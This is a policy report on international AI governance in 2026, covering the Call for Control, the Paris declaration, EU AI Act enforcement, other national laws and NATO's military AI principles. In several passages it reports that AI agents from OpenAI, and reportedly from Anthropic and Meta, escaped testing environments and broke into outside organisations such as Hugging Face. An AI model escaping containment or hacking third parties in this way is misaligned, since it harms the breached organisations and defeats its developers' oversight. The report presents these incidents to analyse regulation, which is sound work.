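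The G7's Hiroshima process improved how AI companies report their practices, but not how those reports are checked. The G7 governments began it in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and that October they agreed a code of conduct listing eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in which companies answer standard questions and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had not. Many of the others that reported, including several Japanese telecoms and IT firms, were far from the frontier of AI development. The common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and to see which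 have not answered.

### The Call for Control of September 2026

The next large declaration followed a series of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* says Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower AI development.

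Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The signatories made three demands, each addressed to a different group, but did not ask for a slowdown.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
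2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

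The first demand is incomplete because companies can test their own models, but only governments can require all companies to do so, and the second demand does not ask governments to pass such a law. The signatories also left the thresholds undefined. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the Call creates neither a UN agency nor a compulsory testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate all of this later.

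Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eleven belong to NATO: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The range of countries is unusually wide for a Nordic initiative, though they make up about a tenth of the UN's members.

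The Call remains open to other leaders, but it is hard to tell whether any joined later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. One country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* cites a Politico report that Italy and Poland did not sign either. Among the countries that control supply-chain chokepoints, the Netherlands and Germany signed, while Japan and South Korea did not. Two days earlier, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

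Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both powers. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, under Britain's 2027 presidency, would take up the matter, because those groups are more focused than the UN. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the text.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the approach too timid. He argued that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that the companies can carry on as before during the years a global agreement would take. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his proposal that the EU and the US government enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. His argument is strong in Brussels, where von der Leyen signed the Call while heading the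 body that enforces the EU's AI law. It offers less to Kenya or Singapore, which have few practical means of prosecuting a developer in California. For them, a common text may be one of the few ways to press their case.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Macron, who had not signed the Call, held his own meeting on 9 November 2026, and about 50 people took part in person or by video. It continued discussions from the G7 summit at Évian in June. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reported that Macron had urged wealthy democracies at the summit to work together on regulating advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails. This time, governments and companies signed the same document.

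*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already backed the Call. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Early reports mentioned only seven companies. Four civil-society and research bodies also signed: SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, the French institute Ifri, and LawZero, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. The list is still open to new signatories.

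The signatories first committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and tests, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over a model. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and add them to a public repository, which could include testing protocols and stress-test results. The work would draw on an existing network of government testing institutes.

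Their second commitment divides responsibility by role. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

The third concerns information. The signatories will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

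The promises on shutdown and outside evaluation are specific enough to check. In a year, a journalist could ask OpenAI which experts evaluated its latest model and what they published. But the French announcement gave no sanctions and no timetable, as Libnanews (2026) observed, even though the Seoul record suggests that deadlines change what companies do. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as toothless. It also noted the lack of shared risk limits, without which each developer can continue to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

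The second commitment also contains a loophole. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that authority is mainly the US government, which did not sign. If it sets no demanding standard, American companies can keep this commitment while doing very little.

The official copies differ on one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas where the parties saw an urgent need for results. The Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

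Several governments took part without signing. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported technical exchanges on risk but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and said he would take the subject to the G20. Three days later Britain issued a separate joint statement on AI security and international governance with Norway, which had signed the declaration (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

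Corporate participation has shrunk since Seoul. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu signed the 2024 commitments there but did not sign in Paris. Only five of the ten companies that signed in Paris had also signed in Seoul, and most of the other five are small European or Japanese developers.

| Text | Date | Governments | United States | China | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | None |
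| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | None | – | – | 16, later 20 |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| Call for Control | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| Paris declaration | November 2026 | 6 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign | 10 |

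### The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace

Governments have tried voluntary norms in cybersecurity, a subject closely related to AI, for more than a decade. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Brazil and Kenya, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under these norms a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. It should also respond when another state asks for help. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly, by consensus, called on all UN members to be guided by the group's report.

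That same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. From 2023 the United States also accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power, water and transport networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denies this. If the accusations are right, Russia broke the most important norm it had helped draft, and China prepared to break it.

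The diplomacy also suffered. A successor group of experts broke up in 2017 without a report, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. The UN then ran two parallel processes, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. But no government renounced the norms. All UN members endorsed them again in 2021, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to continue the work.

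Defenders accept that the norms did not stop Russia. They argue that an agreed text makes accusations easier, because a victim can point to a rule that the attacker's own government has endorsed, without first having to argue that it exists. Groups of allies have used the norms this way when publicly blaming Russia and China for attacks. Penalties require a separate decision. The EU used its own law to impose its first cyber sanctions in 2020, on people and organisations from Russia, China and North Korea.

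Another defence is that negotiating norms can help governments work together between crises. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, argue that the process of building a norm can matter as much as the finished text, because officials get to know one another and learn to explain their conduct in common terms. The UN talks produced a directory, open since 2024, that officials can use to find their counterparts in other countries during an incident. Southeast Asian governments used the eleven norms as a checklist for their own cyber agencies. It is impossible to measure whether the norms also prevented attacks, because governments do not announce the operations they decided against.

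AI declarations have less support from major powers than the cyber norms, but compliance with them is easier to check. The United States, China and Russia all helped write the cyber norms, whereas neither of the two powers signed the Call or the Paris declaration. However, states conduct cyber operations in secret and deny them, while companies release their models publicly, and anyone can see whether they have published an outside evaluation. A government that wants to hold OpenAI to the Paris declaration can therefore begin by asking for the evaluation. With Google or Meta, it would have to rely on the Seoul commitments instead.

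## Domestic law that reaches foreign developers

Governments that want more than promises from AI developers can pass laws. A foreign government has no authority over a laboratory in California, but it can make safety duties a condition of selling in its own market. The developer can then comply everywhere, comply only in that market, or leave it.

Whether a developer complies with a country's rules everywhere, complies only in that country or leaves depends on how much the market is worth and how much a separate version costs. In an invented example, a developer earns $1.5 billion a year in the regulated market. One compliant version worldwide would cost $300 million a year, and a separate version for that market would cost $400 million. The developer complies everywhere, and customers in other countries benefit too. If the separate version costs only $100 million, the developer complies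 only in that market. If the market brings in just $50 million, the developer leaves. Because its market is larger, the EU can ask for much more than Kenya or Chile can.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Few states outside the two powers have used their markets this way. The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. Between 8 June and 30 July, the researchers searched official texts for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They kept a text if it defined general-purpose AI (or a subclass such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to such models. For each provision, they recorded its legal force and who had to act. If a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Language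 models did much of the extraction, but a researcher checked every record against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Of these, 85 (22%) are in binding law, including 26 in the EU and 18 in Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Governments agree much more on which subjects to address than on whether to make the provisions binding. Sixteen jurisdictions are active in at least three of the four areas, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen.

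The gap is clearest in model testing, where only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law and 90 rely at least partly on self-assessment. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. The discrepancy is hard to settle because the team had no proficient Korean reader and worked from AI-assisted translations. Either way, at most two legal systems in the sample have such a duty.

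A count like this measures what governments have written, not what companies do. Japan has no binding provisions in the dataset, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. The totals are also a poor guide to how strict the rules are, because the researchers usually made one record per section of a text, however demanding or vague it was. They based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They left out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules.

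### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two levels of duties for companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model.

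The second level applies to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses such a risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

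A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to comply with the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show that it does so in another way.

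A company that signs the code is not presumed to comply with EU law, because that presumption applies only to companies that follow an official technical standard. Schwab and colleagues note that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to make such a code valid for the whole industry.

The EU's AI Act applies in stages, and the EU has postponed some of them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring.

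| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The postponement does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so a company can have different duties for its older and newer models.

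### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with worldwide sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which is no more than a year of compliance costs in the invented example above. The Office can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

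The EU AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks on compliance. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

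In the autumn the Commission put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes and break-ins that summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told reporters in Lisbon that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as a duty under the Act. Schwab and colleagues read the rules as not going that far, so the first cases may have to settle the question.

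The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg on 4 December. Officially, it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has not yet fined any developer under these rules.

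The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face is an American company, so the case may depend on whether the breaches also reached organisations in the EU. The Commission has asked whether they did. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the escapes could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

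If the lawyers are right, a law that regulates sales will not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, because a developer can lose control of a model months before offering it to a European customer, or without ever offering it to one.

Enforcement is also politically risky. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", Soares reported. Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Commission to act early because she expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

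### South Korea's law and Brazil's bill

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the mapping with binding, economy-wide duties that reach model developers. Its AI Framework Act of 2025 and a decree of January 2026 require AI businesses to assess and manage risks, whether they develop models or use them in products.

The Korean threshold is much harder to reach than the European one. The Korean duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, are state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore falls outside the Korean class, but counts as a systemic risk in the EU unless its developer can show otherwise.

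The Korean law also lacks a channel for reporting serious incidents. Voluntary guidelines call for financial companies to tell their supervisor at once if an AI incident could spread through the financial system, but the guidelines do not cover the model's developer. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further rule for the largest models, which might fill part of the gap.

Brazil would go further than South Korea if its main AI bill, introduced in 2023, became law. The bill would require providers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents, although it leaves the reporting deadline to sectoral authorities. It was still in committee at the end of July 2026. Brazil's existing binding rules on AI are in criminal, judicial and electoral law, and none requires a developer to test a model. One requires courts to report harmful events involving generative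 AI within 72 hours, a clearer deadline than the "without undue delay" in the EU Act for developers of the riskiest models.

### Whether EU rules set a world standard

The EU's data-protection law changed how companies treated personal data far outside Europe. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because it is cheaper than keeping two systems. Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act will have the same effect, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the argument.

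J. Christoph argues in an April 2026 article for the AI Policy Bulletin that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data-protection compliance. To meet the data-protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and a weaker system for other countries would have been an extra expense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation, which costs little because the developer has already paid for the model. Frontier models could be an exception, Christoph writes, if the EU requires changes to the model itself and specifies them early enough. Otherwise companies will build their own interim compliance systems, which become costly to unify later.

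By contrast, M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, argues that the Code of Practice becomes a global baseline for the companies that signed it. The code's safety measures apply to the whole model rather than to the products built on it. A signatory would have to customise its model for each market to avoid applying them elsewhere, so keeping a single version is cheapest.

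Each is right about some of the duties. A training summary or a file for regulators is paperwork that a developer can easily withhold from customers in Brazil. But model weights have to be protected everywhere, because a thief who steals them from a poorly guarded server in any country has the same model that Europeans use. A dangerous-capability test also needs to be run only once per model, and the results are useful everywhere.

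Safeguards are the difficult case for Iradukunda. Anthropic already varied them by customer with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a developer could in principle vary them by country too. Whether it would depends on how much the safeguards cost and how many customers dislike them, and the Act's first months of enforcement have produced no evidence on that.

The EU's rules for powerful models could also spread if other legislatures copied them, but so far legislatures have mostly borrowed other parts of the Act. Schwab and colleagues found that countries outside the EU had adopted its category of high-risk applications, while only South Korea had anything close to its separate class of powerful models. Chile's government proposed a text modelled closely on the Act, but business, academics and civil society all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has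 not advanced it. Switzerland has done almost nothing of its own, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the reach of the EU law.

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, question whether copying rules is the right aim. They studied 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and argue that different rules can serve the same purpose. Their argument is easier to accept for problems such as biased credit scoring, where a local regulator can deal with the local lender, than for the safety of a model trained abroad.

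### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty could commit many states to similar domestic laws without any of them copying the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it requires parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members and the EU negotiated it with eleven non-member states, none of them from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

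The convention was still not in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and only the EU had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified, so they must not defeat the treaty's purpose but do not have to carry out its terms.

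The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments that sign it gain a reputation for supporting binding rules, but the text is broad enough that signing forces no immediate change at home. Ratification often requires parliamentary approval or new legislation. Ratification would also create a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it but could not punish anyone.

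Even if it were in force, the convention would do little to control frontier models. It covers AI systems in general and contains no duties specific to the most capable ones. Each party can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. The convention excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for military systems, so neither text governs how allied armed forces use AI.

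## NATO's standards for military AI

NATO has its own rules for the military AI that those two texts leave out. The alliance, which now has 32 members, agreed six principles of responsible use in 2021, set up a review board in 2022 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. None of this is legally binding, but NATO has spent decades getting separate armed forces to work to common standards, and some of its methods could apply to AI.

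### How NATO makes a rule

A NATO text on military AI may be a strategy, which sets political aims, or a standardisation agreement, which fixes technical details. National delegations negotiate the draft in the Digital Policy Committee. It passes without a vote if no member objects, and ministers or heads of government then endorse the most important texts. Each member applies the text through its own military rules, budgets and purchases, because NATO itself owns very few weapons.

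NATO has hundreds of standardisation agreements on subjects such as air defence, maritime awareness and data formats, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). Such technical standards need little enforcement. For example, allied aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries exchange data on targets using a standard called Link 16. A jet without it could not share its radar data, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to include it.

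Such a standard can also hold armies back for decades. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that Link 16 carries only processed data because the computers of its time could not have handled more. A radar has to turn its echoes into confirmed targets before sharing them, and it discards any it cannot identify. Combining the discarded echoes from several radars might have revealed an aircraft that each one missed.

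Members have no such practical incentive to follow principles of conduct, because a targeting system trained on badly biased data connects to the network as easily as any other. NATO's strongest tool for changing members' behaviour is its defence planning process, which sets each member targets for forces and equipment and reviews its progress. A member cannot block its own targets if all the others accept them. The 2024 strategy calls for AI commitments through this process, but they concern how much AI members adopt, not whether they follow the principles.

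### The six principles

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's principles for military AI in October 2021, as part of its first AI strategy. The principles apply to every AI system that NATO or a member develops or considers deploying for defence.

| Principle | What members promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies | Members have different laws and treaty duties |
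| Responsibility and accountability | To use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Whether a person must approve each strike |
| Explainability and traceability | To make systems appropriately understandable and open to review | How much explanation is enough |
| Reliability | To define each use clearly and test safety, security and robustness for that use throughout the system's life | What counts as passing |
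| Governability | To be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | How fast, and on whose order |
| Bias mitigation | To take active steps against unintended bias in systems and data | How much bias is tolerable |

NATO calls the principles a baseline and notes that some members already had their own. The Pentagon had adopted five principles in 2020 that closely resemble all of NATO's except lawfulness, so the United States was agreeing to principles it had largely written. Members still disagree about how much control a human must keep over a weapon. Defense News' *Survival of the quickest* (2025) reported that 25 countries signed a declaration on this at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain did not.

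Reliability and governability are the easiest principles to turn into tests. A defence ministry buying software that spots tanks in drone footage could ask for its error rate on snow-covered ground and for proof that an operator can stop it within a second. General-purpose models are harder to test because the reliability principle depends on "explicit, well-defined use cases", and a frontier model has thousands of possible uses. An army could test a model for summarising reports and then find that staff were using it to suggest targets.

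### The 2024 revision

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. It kept the six principles but distinguished frontier models from AI built for a single task. It also increased the number of intended outcomes from six to nine. Members wanted, among other things, more standards and assessment templates, a bigger NATO role in shaping international norms, and a shared system for testing AI.

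The testing would draw on DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, whose network had 182 test centres in 28 member countries by March 2024. These centres cover many technologies besides AI. Under the strategy, they are to check whether an AI application is safe and consistent with the principles, which is more than any of the summit declarations provided for. But NATO also called it vital to use generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable, and did not require systems to pass a test first.

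It is hard to judge how much members committed to. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that on the day of the summit NATO had released only a summary with few details. The public summary contains no deadlines or numerical targets, though the full text may.

### What the Review Board can do

The Data and AI Review Board is responsible for putting the principles into practice. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The Board writes guides and assessment tools, and people running AI projects in NATO's commands and agencies must periodically assess their own compliance. According to NATO, those bodies will also have to meet a certification standard once the Board issues it. National governments can choose whether to adopt any of these measures.

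The Board's mandate gives it no power to inspect a member's systems, stop a purchase or make a violation public. The Board also has instructions not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

The certification standard was to be the Board's main product. It would certify how people designed and reviewed a system, not how well the system performs. Work began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of that year. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), which includes a detailed timeline and was current to 30 November 2026, records the start of that work but no finished standard. The Board may have issued one internally, but an unpublished standard would do little for companies, which were among its intended users.

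There is little evidence that members follow the principles, and most of it consists of statements of intent. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) describes the principles as a guide for the fund, which invests €1 billion in start-ups on behalf of 24 allies. The most concrete example comes from the United States, where the Pentagon under President Biden built an interactive checklist for developing AI safely and legally and was also preparing guides for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. No public record shows a member cancelling or redesigning a weapon because of NATO's principles.

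American policy has since moved away from NATO's common principles. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that the second Trump administration "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy because of competition with China. A presidential memorandum calls for the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. European governments now have less reason to assume, as they had before, that the AI-enabled weapons they buy from the United States will keep meeting the principles, and the Review Board cannot check this for them.

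### The Ankara summit

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) has half a sentence on AI, in which the leaders wrote that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not mention the principles, testing or safety. They also did not mention which allies could use restricted American models, a dispute that Stanciuc had described as hanging over the meeting.

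The omission is weaker evidence of a change in NATO's position than it seems. Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) points out that the declaration had only six clauses, compared with nearly forty in the Washington declaration two years earlier, so many other subjects were left out too. In a speech on 23 November, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, stressed the need for human control over decisions made with AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*.

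The alliance's recent programmes, however, favour speed. A 2025 plan commits members to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months and encourages them to accept more risk in doing so. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's military modernisation, told reporters in November that the alliance would certainly lose a war if it slowed everything down.

### The agreement with OpenAI

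On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was supplying NATO with AI for cyber defence. The customer is the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. Its staff use Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and fix vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company put NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both what the models read and what they write. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

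The tools appear useful. OpenAI cites a November review in which the EU's cyber agencies used its models and others to examine 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws it found and confirmed that 95% were genuine. OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a NATO-affiliated exercise in which participants built and ran AI agents for cyber operations under human oversight.

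The agreement could give NATO some influence over a frontier developer that its principles alone do not. OpenAI says it is "fully committed" to those principles. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is the kind of unintended behaviour that the governability principle addresses. As a customer, NATO can ask what OpenAI has changed since the break-in and make the contract depend on the answer. Neither side has announced any such condition or any outside check.

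NATO does not seem to consider itself tied to one supplier. The agency's director general, Dylan Browne, said that experience with the tools would help it control costs and compare competing products before buying, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. That would be a natural time to compare the companies' safety records too.

### Secrecy and differing laws

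NATO officials complain more about data-sharing rules than about AI itself. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May 2026 that the 32 members share commercially gathered intelligence through exceptions and workarounds. He wants new rules on classification, contracts and the release of information. Vandier said in November, in Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*, that the technology exists but the alliance cannot share classified data on a large scale.

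AI makes it even harder for allies to share secret intelligence. Normally the country that produced a secret decides who may see it. If a model combines British intercepts, German satellite images and a Polish agent's report into one warning of an attack, all three governments may have to agree before a Spanish commander can read it, and it may be impossible to tell which sentence came from which source. If engineers also trained the model on the secret material, any user might be able to extract some of it. Lynch added that allies need to know whose model produced an assessment, on what data and with what confidence.

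Vandier expects NATO to need commercial cloud services from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google, but he told reporters that confidentiality was "the big problem", according to Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*. He thinks AI can partly solve this by selecting the information an ally needs and masking the rest.

Differences between national AI laws are also an obstacle, though the public evidence is limited. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports Lynch as saying that these differences make it harder for members' satellite and mapping intelligence to work together. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look divided, and Military Times' account of Lynch's speech that month does not include the remark. The claim is still plausible, because NATO's head of digital transformation,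 Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, named "national rules" alongside classification and trust as the usual bottleneck in The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*. The EU's AI Act exempts systems for purely military use, but a mapping tool that the police also use can be covered by the Act in Germany and by no similar law in the United States.

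### Could NATO govern advanced AI?

The best argument for trying to set military AI standards through NATO is its members' purchasing power. Members announced more than $50 billion in new procurement at Ankara and have promised to spend 5% of their economic output on defence and security by 2035. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* urges NATO to make interoperability standards compulsory for all new surveillance and intelligence equipment. Contracts for that equipment could also require independent tests, incident reports and a working shutdown mechanism. Governments could set these terms without a new treaty, and suppliers that refused them would lose the sale.

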